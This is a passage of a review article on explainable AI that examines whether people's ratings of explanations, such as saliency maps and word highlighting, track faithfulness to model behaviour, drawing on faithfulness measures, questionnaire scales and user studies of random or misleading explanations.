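# Whether people's ratings of model explanations track faithfulness to model behaviour

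## What faithfulness and perceived quality mean and how they are measured

An explanation of a machine-learning model is information that tells a person why the model produced an output, or how it works in general. Large models compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers that people can't interpret directly, so a research field called explainable AI develops and tests ways to explain them. The most common type of explanation it produces is the feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. A saliency map shows these scores as highlighting over an image, text or curve. A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one and is used in its place. Language models also produce explanations in words. A self-explanation is the model's own account of why it gave an answer, and reasoning text (also called a reasoning trace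 or chain of thought) is the step-by-step text it writes before the answer.

Any of these can look good to a reader and still misdescribe what the model did. Take a toy sentiment classifier, a program that decides how positive a review is, with this scoring rule:

score = 0.5 × "great" + 2.0 × "Friday"

Suppose a model scores a review by adding 0.5 if it contains "great" and 2 if it contains "Friday", and ignores every other word. A model could learn this rule if the happy customers in its training data tended to visit on Fridays. The review "Great food, visited Friday" scores 2.5. One explanation of that score highlights "great", and another highlights "Friday". Most readers would prefer the first, because "great" is a word of praise and "Friday" is not. But the second is more faithful, because deleting "Friday" lowers the score to 0.5, while deleting "great" lowers it only to 2.

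The usual definitions of faithfulness and plausibility come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness, which other papers call fidelity or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Because an explanation simplifies the model, it will always differ from the model on some inputs, so they proposed assessing how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

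Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, argued that faithfulness and plausibility are independent because the system behind an explanation can change while the explanation stays the same. In the toy case, suppose the two weights are exchanged, so that "great" now counts 2.0 and "Friday" 0.5. The review still scores 2.5 and the highlighting still falls on "great". The reader sees no difference, so plausibility is unchanged, but the highlighting is now mostly right instead of mostly wrong. Schuff and colleagues concluded that explanation quality has several dimensions and that no single score can capture them. The argument proves only that these dimensions can vary separately. Finding out how often they do in practice takes experiments, which need a way to measure each dimension.

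### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers measure faithfulness by deleting parts of the input, comparing the explanation with a known right answer, or checking whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on changed inputs.

The toy example used deletion. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) restates two standard deletion measures from DeYoung and colleagues (2020). Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. On the raw toy score, "Friday" has a comprehensiveness of 2.0 and a sufficiency of 0.5, while "great" has 0.5 and 2.0, so "Friday" does better on both measures.

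The two measures agree because the toy model only adds. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) considers models that accept either of two inputs. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains "great" or "tasty", and a review contains both. The output stays the same whether "great" is deleted or is the only word kept, so the word looks useless on comprehensiveness but perfect on sufficiency. A sentence with missing words or a photograph with a patch blanked out may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the model may be reacting to the damage. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that deletion scores also depend on how the researcher alters the input.

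Overlap measures avoid some of these problems, but they need a known correct explanation to compare against, which nobody has for an ordinary model. Researchers usually solve this by planting one in the training data. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) inserts a marker word into copies of real texts and labels those copies by that word alone. It trains one model on the original data and another on a mixture of the original texts and the altered copies, confirms that the second model has learned the shortcut, and then checks whether each explanation method ranks the marker word at the top.

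Zhou and colleagues went further by making an artefact the only feature that could predict the label. They trained 100 image classifiers, each on two easily confused bird species, after assigning the labels at random and adding an artefact such as a watermark or a blur to every picture in one class. About 70% of the classifiers passed 95% accuracy, which they could hardly have done without using the artefact. A faithful saliency map should then put nearly all of its importance on the altered region, but none of the five methods tested did so consistently. The best, SHAP, which divides credit among inputs by a rule from game theory, put an average of 69% of the importance there when the region covered 40% of the image. Random highlighting would have put about 40% there.

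Some overlap scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Many benchmarks compare explanations with passages that human annotators marked as relevant, and a match shows that the explanation resembles human reasoning. These scores may not measure even plausibility very well. Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate the answers and supporting sentences of ten real question-answering systems and five artificial ones, and most of the correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5.

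The remaining approach treats an explanation as a prediction. If an attribution gives "Friday" 2.0 points, then removing "Friday" should lower the score by 2.0 points. Yeh and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure called infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and observed changes in score over many changes to the input. For single-word deletions in the toy example, the attribution (great 0.5, Friday 2.0) has an infidelity of zero. If the two values are swapped, each prediction is off by 1.5 and the infidelity is 2.25. For a surrogate model, the equivalent measure is the share of the original model's outputs that it reproduces. Researchers have built a similar score for language models' self-explanations.

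A surrogate can match a model's outputs without relying on the same features, so matching outputs is limited evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a model relies mainly on the word "Friday" to classify reviews, and every test review contains both "great" and "Friday" or neither. A surrogate that looks only for "great" would reproduce every verdict but never mention "Friday". In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) warn that explanations with similar fidelity scores can give inconsistent pictures of the same model. They instead build artificial data from which they can remove one component without visible damage, and use the resulting change in the model's output as the ground truth for judging explanations.

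So the measures can disagree, and Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small case in which they do. A model has four on/off inputs and scores 20 when all are on. Switching them off one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. The case compares three attributions, and the deletion measures use the top two inputs from each.

| Attribution to inputs 1–4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
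|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is the most faithful on one measure. Shanklin and colleagues put this down to ambiguity in what an explanation asserts, rather than to measurement error. Highlighting a set of words can mean either "the output depends on these" or "these would have been enough". They argue that calling an explanation faithful makes sense only once someone has specified what it is supposed to assert, which must depend on how it will be used. This seems right, and it means that a finding about "faithfulness" is a finding about one measure of it. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) identifies limits in both comparing explanations with a right answer and measuring sensitivity to important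 inputs, and proposes a measure that relies on neither.

Stability, which papers sometimes conflate with faithfulness, is how little an explanation changes between similar inputs or between repeated runs. An explanation that always highlights "great" is perfectly stable but still wrong about the toy model. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) uses the repeated-runs version, the average similarity of the explanations that one method gives for the same case. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, use the similar-inputs version, which they call robustness, and complain that other papers call the same quantity "stability" or even "fidelity".

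### Measuring what people think of an explanation

Perceived explanation quality is how satisfying, clear, complete or helpful people say an explanation is. The best-known questionnaire for measuring it is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018). Their paper, *Metrics for Explainable AI*, defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used the scale, having participants rate eight statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", including that the explanations seem complete, contain enough detail and let the reader judge when to trust the model. None of the eight is about whether the explanation matches what the model did, which most respondents would have no way of knowing.

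Hoffman and colleagues called their scale valid. They had asked 35 people at a research meeting whether each item was essential, and found good internal consistency, meaning that answers to the different items rose and fell together. Then eight volunteers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technologies such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large gap, but with so few people it fell just short of statistical significance. Baer and colleagues write that the scale "has not been psychometrically validated", which is fair by the normal standards of questionnaire design. The bad explanations contained some false statements, but they were also sparse and padded with irrelevant details, so even a clear result would not have shown that people notice falsehood itself. Some experimenters test for the same weakness with a placebic explanation,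 which has the form of an explanation but carries no information about the decision.

A newer scale was developed and tested much more carefully. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) aimed to measure how well people feel they can predict what a system will do. They used expert review and interviews to cut 60 candidate statements to six, such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner", each rated on seven levels of agreement. In a validation study, 200 people each saw one of five versions of a fictional classifier that sorted coloured shapes, some versions more consistent than others. The version they saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their ratings.

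A follow-up study by the same team tested the scale with another 200 people on a working sentiment classifier that adds up word scores, much like the "Friday" model. Participants who saw the word scores as a heatmap felt better able to predict the classifier than those who saw the same values as a bar chart, but explanation format had no detectable effect on how well they predicted it. Adding random noise to the classifier made predictions worse but did not lower ratings. The simple correlation between ratings and correct predictions was 0.05, although a more flexible statistical model, which allowed for trust and several other factors, did link higher ratings to moderately better predictions. Good psychometrics show that a questionnaire measures one coherent feeling, but that feeling can still be mistaken. Because the explanations in this study were faithful by construction, it can't show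 whether ratings track faithfulness.

### Usefulness and the links between the three

Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's measured performance on a task, compared with no explanation or with another one. One such task is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output, usually from the input and the explanation. For example, the toy model gives the new review "Awful food, visited Friday" a positive verdict (2.0). A person who has learned from earlier explanations that "Friday" matters will predict this, while someone who has learned to look for "great" will probably get it wrong. Researchers treat success as a sign of understanding, as Baer and colleagues did in an experiment with four levels of correctness. The sign is imperfect, because with photographs people can often guess a good classifier's output by recognising the object, whatever the explanation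 shows.

Other studies measure task performance, such as how often a person makes the right decision with the model's help. The main hazard in these studies is overreliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is wrong. In a goal-directed task, a person uses the model or its explanation to achieve a specified result, such as changing a classifier's prediction.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would not reflect how the model reached its answers.

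Hoffman and colleagues hypothesise that good, satisfying explanations give users an accurate picture of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. This hypothesis combines three links that need separate tests: whether people give higher ratings to more faithful explanations, whether more faithful explanations improve performance, and whether highly rated explanations improve performance. Evidence for two of these does not establish the third. For example, if faithfulness correlates at 0.5 with ratings, and ratings at 0.5 with performance, the correlation between faithfulness and performance could lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020), which Schuff and colleagues cite, gives reason to doubt the link between ratings and performance. People trusted one decision aid more and called it more helpful, but performed significantly better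 with the other.

### Wrong about the model or wrong about the world

"Incorrect explanation" has two meanings in this literature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features responsible for the true label from those that drive the model's prediction, and an explanation can be wrong about either. Faithfulness concerns only the features that drive the prediction. Highlighting "Friday" is faithful to the toy model, which relies on that word, even though the day of the week does not make the food good. Highlighting "great" would be mostly unfaithful, although it is a sensible reason to think a restaurant is good.

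Many user studies vary whether an explanation is correct about the task, not whether it is faithful to the model. Baer and colleagues review three experiments that manipulated correctness directly, in which participants identified birds (Morrison and colleagues), classified architectural styles (Spitzer and colleagues) or solved logic puzzles (Cabitza and colleagues). The faulty explanations contained plain mistakes, such as a description that did not fit the bird in the picture, and they made people's decisions worse. A participant can catch that kind of mistake by looking at the bird, but catching an unfaithful explanation takes knowledge of the model, and an explanation that highlights "great" gives the reader no reason to suspect a problem. Baer and colleagues could not separate the two errors either, because their simulated AI was always right, so an explanation that was correct about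 the AI was also correct about the task. They suggest that future experiments vary the two independently.

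## Random and low-fidelity explanations of classifiers

The simplest way to make an explanation unfaithful is to highlight parts of the input at random. If people can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones at all, they should notice when the highlighting has nothing to do with the model. Two early experiments tested this, one with tweets and one with photographs of faces.

### Random words in tweets

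In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to imagine running a company's social media account and having to pick out offensive tweets. Each participant labelled 15 tweets alone, then again with a classifier's predictions on the screen. Participants read in the instructions that the second batch was "very similar", but it was the same 15 tweets. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave usable answers.

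Each participant worked with one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The last was a copy of the first, trained on reversed labels. Some participants saw tweets with the four words that had most influenced the classifier highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting. To check that the influential words were more faithful explanations, Papenmeier and colleagues ran a sufficiency test, giving each classifier only the four highlighted words. The classifiers' predictions matched their original ones at least 97% of the time with the influential words and 72–77% with the random ones. Guessing would match about half the time, so the random words were poor explanations but still carried some information.

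In the experiment, Papenmeier and colleagues measured trust in two ways. Stated trust was a participant's average score on a 19-item questionnaire. Behavioural trust was how often a participant gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one, as a share of the opportunities to do so. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, also recorded both self-reported trust and how often people revised their answers to match a model's. The two measures can disagree, since someone may praise a system but ignore its advice, or the reverse.

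The table gives the results for the two better classifiers. The last two columns show how often people switched to the classifier's verdict after initially disagreeing with it.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlighted words | Stated trust | Switched when the classifier was wrong | Switched when the classifier was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% | 32% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% | 19% |
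| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% | 26% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% | 27% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% | 19% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% | 33% |

With the accurate classifier, people reported the same trust for both kinds of highlighting but followed the classifier about twice as often when the highlighting was faithful. Papenmeier and colleagues concluded that an explanation's truthfulness can influence what people do without changing what they report. The evidence for this is thin, because a classifier with 97% accuracy makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had about one chance to follow it into error. With roughly 32 people per condition, 36% against 17% is about 11 people against 5, a gap that chance alone could produce. Papenmeier and colleagues also call the behavioural results ambiguous and say the measure needs validation.

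The comparison with no highlighting gives stronger evidence. People who saw no highlighting stated the most trust in the accurate classifier but were the least likely to swap a right answer for its wrong one. Their stated trust therefore did not match their behaviour, though the questionnaire asks about the system in general and the behavioural measure depends on a single tweet. They also swapped significantly less often than people who saw faithful highlighting, which suggests that faithful highlighting encouraged overreliance.

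Random highlighting did lower stated trust in the 76% classifier, and people's ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that this classifier's three or four mistakes per batch made people more attentive. But readers can find random highlighting odd without knowing anything about the classifier, as when "the" and "on" are highlighted in an insult. The experiment did not test highlighting that looked sensible but misdescribed the classifier, such as highlighting "great" in the toy review, which Papenmeier and colleagues left for future research. The drop in trust could therefore be a reaction to implausibility alone.

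Accuracy affected participants' ratings more than either kind of highlighting did. Stated trust in the 3% classifier was about 2 in all three conditions. Participants also rated it as much less predictable than the 97% classifier (about 2 versus 3). But it always returned the opposite verdict, so anyone who noticed this could predict it just as easily. Participants seem to have judged predictability by whether the classifier was right.

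### Random saliency maps on faces

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran a larger experiment in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, with 1,058 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Some had no help, while others saw a neural network's prediction, with or without a saliency map. The predictions always came from the same well-trained network, so only the map varied.

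Faithful maps came from this network and mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. Spurious maps came from a second network, which Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs whose backgrounds were brighter for older people. These maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. Random maps showed blobs of colour near the edge of the picture.

People who guessed ages alone were off by an average of 10.0 years, and seeing the network's prediction cut this to 8.4. Adding a map made little difference. The average error was 8.0 years with faithful maps, 8.5 with spurious ones and 8.7 with random ones, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The maps also had no significant effect on trust, which Chu and colleagues measured as how close a person's guess came to the network's prediction, even for photographs on which the network did badly. Introducing the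 network as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot and no explanation, led to an average error of 8.0 years, the same as with faithful maps.

Afterwards, participants rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were. Faithful maps averaged 5.37 out of 7, spurious maps 5.05 and random maps 4.71. The averages are in the right order, but faithful and random maps differed by only two-thirds of a point, and maps that highlighted the wall behind someone's head still scored above the midpoint.

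This task probably could not have shown much of an effect. People can judge a face without help, so they could compare the prediction with the photograph and ignore the map. One participant who saw random maps thought that the network was bad at recognising faces, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This was sensible, because the predictions were equally good whatever the map showed, and anyone who rejected them because of a silly map would probably have made worse guesses. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether people noticed the silly maps. Baer and colleagues consider image tasks less suitable for this kind of research because people's intuitions affect what they take from an explanation.

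The sample was also too small to rule out moderate effects. Chu and colleagues chose its size to detect differences of one year, and the gap in error between faithful and random maps was 0.7 years. Their confidence intervals for trust were consistent with faithful maps bringing guesses up to 1.1 years closer to the prediction than no map, and with random maps pushing them up to 1.5 years further away. They acknowledge that effects of that size would be substantial.

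One group saw no predictions but got a short guide to the parts of the face that the network's maps highlighted most often, and their guesses improved by 1.2 years. In the same analysis, seeing predictions improved guesses by 1.8 years. Individual maps without predictions had no significant effect. So the maps did contain something useful, but people could not extract it from individual maps. The experiment is good evidence that people made little use of saliency maps once they had a prediction, but weak evidence about whether they can recognise an unfaithful map.

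### Tasks in which bad explanations mattered

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, got a very different result with cooking videos. They recruited 160 people to answer 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. Three of the four groups had help from a system that was right on 16 of the questions. Its explanations marked the relevant stretches of the video and listed the actions, objects and places it had detected. One group instead saw explanations the system had produced for other questions.

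People with the proper explanations made the fewest errors. Those with mismatched explanations made significantly more errors than people who saw only the system's answers, and more than people who had no system. They also agreed with the system less often, although its answers were the same, and rated its explanations as helpful less often. In this study, ratings, agreement and accuracy were all lower when the explanations were less faithful.

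This result probably differs from Chu and colleagues' because the explanations served a different purpose. People can take in a face at a glance, but finding an event in a video takes time, so participants needed the marked stretches. They could also see when the marks pointed to the wrong thing. The proper explanations did not help them predict the system's answers to 20 new questions more accurately, which suggests that the explanations helped participants do the task but not understand the system.

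Random words and mismatched video clips look wrong as explanations. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested "bogus explanations", which sounded reasonable but had no basis in any model. The 80 participants guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their guesses. The researchers used no real AI and generated the predictions from each participant's guesses so that half the predictions would be right. Half of the participants also saw reasons for the predictions, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

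Spillner and colleagues report that people who saw these reasons were slightly less likely to follow the AI, but the evidence for this is weak. Seven of the 40 people who saw reasons switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who did not, and the average rate of switching was 8% in both groups. The group with reasons also had less cause to switch, because their initial guesses were more often correct (70% against 63%). Stated trust was higher with reasons (a median of −0.22, against −0.55 without, on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people completed that questionnaire. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are not enough to establish a gap between people's stated trust and their behaviour.

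The written comments are more informative. Of the 23 people who commented on the reasons, most found them at least somewhat plausible. Nobody pointed out that some reasons mentioned things like the singer's delivery, which an AI trained only on artist, country and lyrics could not have used. Noticing this sign of unfaithfulness required no technical knowledge.

Experiments in which the explanations contained mistakes about the task provide better evidence of harm. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 136 people identify birds from photographs, first alone and then with a model's answer and an explanation. Half of the answers and half of the explanations were correct. Some participants read a description of the bird, which counted as incorrect if it did not fit the species the model named. Others saw the three most similar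 photographs from the training data, which counted as incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the one named.

Non-experts identified fewer birds when the explanations were incorrect. The share they identified fell from 49% to 43% with descriptions and from 49% to 37% with example photographs. When the model was right, incorrect photographs made them significantly less likely to follow it, while incorrect descriptions made almost no difference. More or less assertive wording, such as "definitely" or "might be", had no detectable effect.

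Incorrect photographs sometimes helped experts. When experts had identified a bird correctly and the model then named the wrong one, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs were incorrect, but only 29% of the time if they were correct. Three matching pictures of the wrong species were more persuasive than a mix of species, which warned experts that the model might be wrong. That warning may well have been faithful, because the photographs came from the model's own features. Three different species could accurately reflect uncertainty in the model's prediction, even though Morrison and colleagues had to class them as incorrect.

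Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles, with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out, but explained that the other words were colours, when the right reason was that they were all names of flowers. Students gave the right answer significantly less often when the chatbot's correct answer came with a misleading explanation like this, and the drop was larger among weaker students. Students' confidence did not fall significantly. Cabitza and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. The misleading explanations also accompanied different puzzles from the other explanations, although those puzzles were, if anything, easier.

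Both experiments varied whether explanations were correct about the task, not whether they were faithful to a model. Morrison and colleagues checked descriptions against a bird guide, and Cabitza and colleagues used no model. In the architecture experiment that Baer and colleagues review, people who had seen incorrect explanations did worse later, when they classified buildings without advice.

### Telling people how faithful an explanation is

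In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) printed a faithfulness score beside each explanation so that participants didn't have to detect faithfulness themselves. They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors heat maps over pictures of butterflies and chest X-rays. The models and maps were invented, so the researchers could pair a very high or very low score with a map that highlighted either the relevant part of the picture or an irrelevant one. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate, then asked them to rate each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

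Who counted as an expert depended on the task. Doctors were the experts on X-rays. Han and colleagues taught only the students to tell male monarch butterflies from females, so the doctors were laypeople on that task. The researchers taught both groups to tell monarchs from another species, the viceroy.

Experts' trust followed agreement with their prior knowledge. Highlighting the relevant part raised their ratings by 0.95 to 1.81 points, which was significant in every comparison, while the faithfulness score had no significant effect. Laypeople's trust tended to rise with the faithfulness score, but only one of the four comparisons, on butterflies, was significant. On X-rays, the largest effect was 0.32 points. These results are too weak to justify Han and colleagues' conclusion that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. Even the significant result only shows that laypeople may use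 a faithfulness score when given one. Participants in the earlier experiments had no such score, and neither do most people who see explanations in practice.

Han and colleagues treat the experts' behaviour as a bias, which is only partly fair. If a faithful map highlights the wrong part of a lung, the model is probably relying on something it shouldn't, and a doctor has good reason to reject it. But a map with a faithfulness score of 0.05 reveals very little about the model, so it is a mistake to draw the same conclusion from it. The experts came close to making this mistake, since agreement with their knowledge added 1.25 to 1.81 points when the score was high and still added 0.95 to 1.47 when it was low. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats", where "F value" refers to the faithfulness score.

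## Guessing an image classifier's mistakes from saliency maps

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposed a mathematical account of how people draw conclusions from saliency maps. It covers a forward-simulation task in which a person sees a photograph and two possible labels, and guesses which one a classifier chose. The account may explain why Han and colleagues' experts favoured heat maps that agreed with their prior knowledge.

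According to the theory, people first assume that the classifier decides as they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. When shown a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each label. They then shift their guess towards the label whose imagined map is the closer match.

### Updating a first guess

Suppose the photograph shows a husky in the snow and the labels are "dog" and "wolf". Before seeing a map, a person is 80% sure that the classifier chose "dog", because the animal looks like a dog. Bayes' rule gives the person's belief after seeing the map:

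P(dog | map) = P(dog) × L(dog) / [P(dog) × L(dog) + P(wolf) × L(wolf)]

P(dog) and P(wolf) are the beliefs before the map, here 0.8 and 0.2. L is the likelihood, which measures how readily the person would have produced this map to justify the label. It depends on how similar the map is to the person's own drawing for that label:

L = λ × exp[−λ × (1 − similarity)]

The positive number λ sets how sharply the likelihood falls as the map and the drawing diverge. Yang and colleagues chose an exponential curve because the psychologist Roger Shepard had found that people generalise from one thing to another in roughly this way as the two become less alike. Similarity is the cosine similarity used in many other fields:

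similarity = Σ mᵢdᵢ / (√Σmᵢ² × √Σdᵢ²)

Here mᵢ is the importance of pixel i in the map on the screen, and dᵢ is its importance in the person's drawing. The result is 1 if the map and the drawing highlight the same areas in the same proportions, and 0 if they don't overlap.

Say the map highlights the snow, which the person would include in a drawing for "wolf" but mostly leave out for "dog". The similarity might be 0.10 for "dog" and 0.46 for "wolf". With λ = 3, the likelihoods are then about 0.2 and 0.6, so:

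P(dog | map) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 0.57

The map fits "wolf" three times as well as "dog", but the person still leans towards "dog" because they started out 80% sure of it. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so a map that fits both drawings equally badly would leave them at 80%. If a classifier relies on something the person would never have drawn for either label, even a perfectly faithful map won't change their guess.

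### The experiment with 89 photographs

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs and ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier that had misclassified 59 of them. Participants chose between the true label and one other, which was the classifier's wrong answer or, if the classifier was right, a label it often confused with the true one. One group of 41 people saw no saliency maps, and another group of 46 saw them. Separate groups made the drawings by outlining the parts of each photograph that mattered for a label.

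Yang and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how often people's predictions match the classifier's outputs. This measures success at forward simulation rather than faithfulness. They did not measure how faithful their saliency maps were.

Without maps, people expected the classifier to be right on 73% of trials, although it was right on only 34%. When it was wrong, they predicted its answer about 33% of the time without maps and 47% with them. When it was right, they did so 86% of the time without maps and 83% with them, a drop that could be due to chance. So the maps helped people spot mistakes, but their accuracy on the misclassified photographs was still no better than a coin toss. The effect also varied between photographs, and the maps made predictions worse on 33 of the 89. Yang and colleagues describe some of those maps as poor. But a faithful map can also mislead, for example when a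 classifier gets the right answer for an odd reason and the map makes people suspect a mistake.

Across the photographs, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with what people guessed after seeing the maps. This figure overstates the theory's success, because the theory starts from the guesses of another group who saw no maps. A fairer test compares the full theory with those guesses alone, and the full theory predicted people's answers significantly better. It also did better than a version that compared maps and drawings by simple pixel differences. The theory may not extend to other kinds of explanation, though. In *CoAX*, Lim (2026) modelled several strategies that people use to predict an AI's decisions from tables of data.

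The 73% figure is weak evidence of belief projection, since people might just expect a classifier to be accurate. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, avoided this problem by using economic choices with no right answer. They had 300 people make the choices themselves and then predict what GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, would choose for a user. When dividing 100 tokens with a stranger, people gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give away 32, but it gave away 49. Those who gave 10 tokens more than average predicted about 3.5 more from GPT-4o. People with more experience of AI were not noticeably less prone to projection, and a second experiment found that people projected onto other people to a similar degree. No one in these experiments saw an explanation, so they support only the theory's first step.

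### Why a faithful map can look wrong

In the theory, a saliency map's persuasiveness depends on how closely it matches the map a person has in mind. Its faithfulness depends on how closely it matches the classifier's behaviour. The two go together only when the classifier relies on the features that people would use. People should therefore find a faithful map unconvincing when it shows the classifier using features they would not, like the highlighting of "Friday" in the toy review. They should be persuaded by an unfaithful map if it highlights features they would use, like "great" in the same review. Yang and colleagues did not test this, because they collected predictions rather than ratings, but it fits the slightly lower ratings that people gave to random saliency maps of faces.

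*Comparability between AI and human cognition and its role in psychological research* reports that saliency maps made by covering parts of an image resembled human attention more than maps made from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. People might therefore prefer the first kind for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested people on a strategy very unlike a human's. They trained a neural network to answer every question about a passage with the first occurrence of the question's last word. Participants marked the words they expected the network to choose, then saw its actual answer before moving on. Even after 15 practice questions, people without highlighting had not noticed this simple rule. They matched the network only 16% of the time and gave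 the true answer 48% of the time.

Highlighting helped a great deal. People matched the alien network 69% of the time with highlighting from plain gradients and 58% with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. So people can overcome belief projection, at least when they see the right answer after each guess and the highlighted words may include it. Integrated gradients did better with an ordinary question-answering network, at 84% compared with 79% for plain gradients. A study that used only the ordinary network would therefore have favoured integrated gradients, even though they worked less well on the alien network.

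In a second experiment, people saw highlighting from two networks and picked the network they thought was better. When one was good and the other mediocre, they were right 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is close to chance. About half of the comments on integrated gradients complained of irrelevant words, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues did not test which method was more faithful, and they point out that it might still be integrated gradients. An explanation may highlight seemingly irrelevant words because it is unfaithful or because the network does rely on those words. González and colleagues suggest using fictional topics, about which people have no prior beliefs, and Baer and colleagues used time series with a similar aim.

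### Misreading highlighted text

The theory also assumes that people perceive a map accurately, which is doubtful for text. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded a random depth of red. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The shading was supposed to show this importance, so nothing else should have affected the ratings.

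Shading had by far the largest effect on ratings. But among equally shaded words, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell, and they were higher in short sentences. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings, which suggests that people confused what mattered to the model with what would matter to them. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would be important. In the toy review, people would probably rate "great" above "Friday" even if both were shaded the same.

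Belief projection predicts the effect of emotive words, but the evidence for that effect is limited. It did not reappear when Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 60 people and integrated gradients from a real sentiment classifier. The effect of word length did reappear, both there and in a German study with 25 people about a fact-checking model. It probably has a simpler cause than belief projection, since a longer word has a larger patch of colour. Bar charts, which give every word the same space, removed the effect of word length but left most of the other distortions. Heatmaps also made people more confident of their predictions in the study by Schuff, Adel and Vu, even though people may misread heatmaps more than bar charts.

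Neighbouring words can also distort how people read a saliency map. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people about highlighted sentences from Wikipedia. Strong shading on one word could make its neighbour seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York", and less important if they were unrelated. These effects appeared with both random shading and SHAP scores, although the influence of the left and right neighbours differed between the two. A person can therefore misunderstand a model even when the highlighting is completely faithful.

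### Choosing explanations to correct belief projection

Before the 2022 theory, members of the same team had tried to correct belief projection by choosing explanations for their likely effect on a learner. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, applied this approach to ResNet-50. For each photograph, Bayesian Teaching considers sets of four training images, two for each possible label, and favours those most likely to lead a simulated learner to the classifier's answer:

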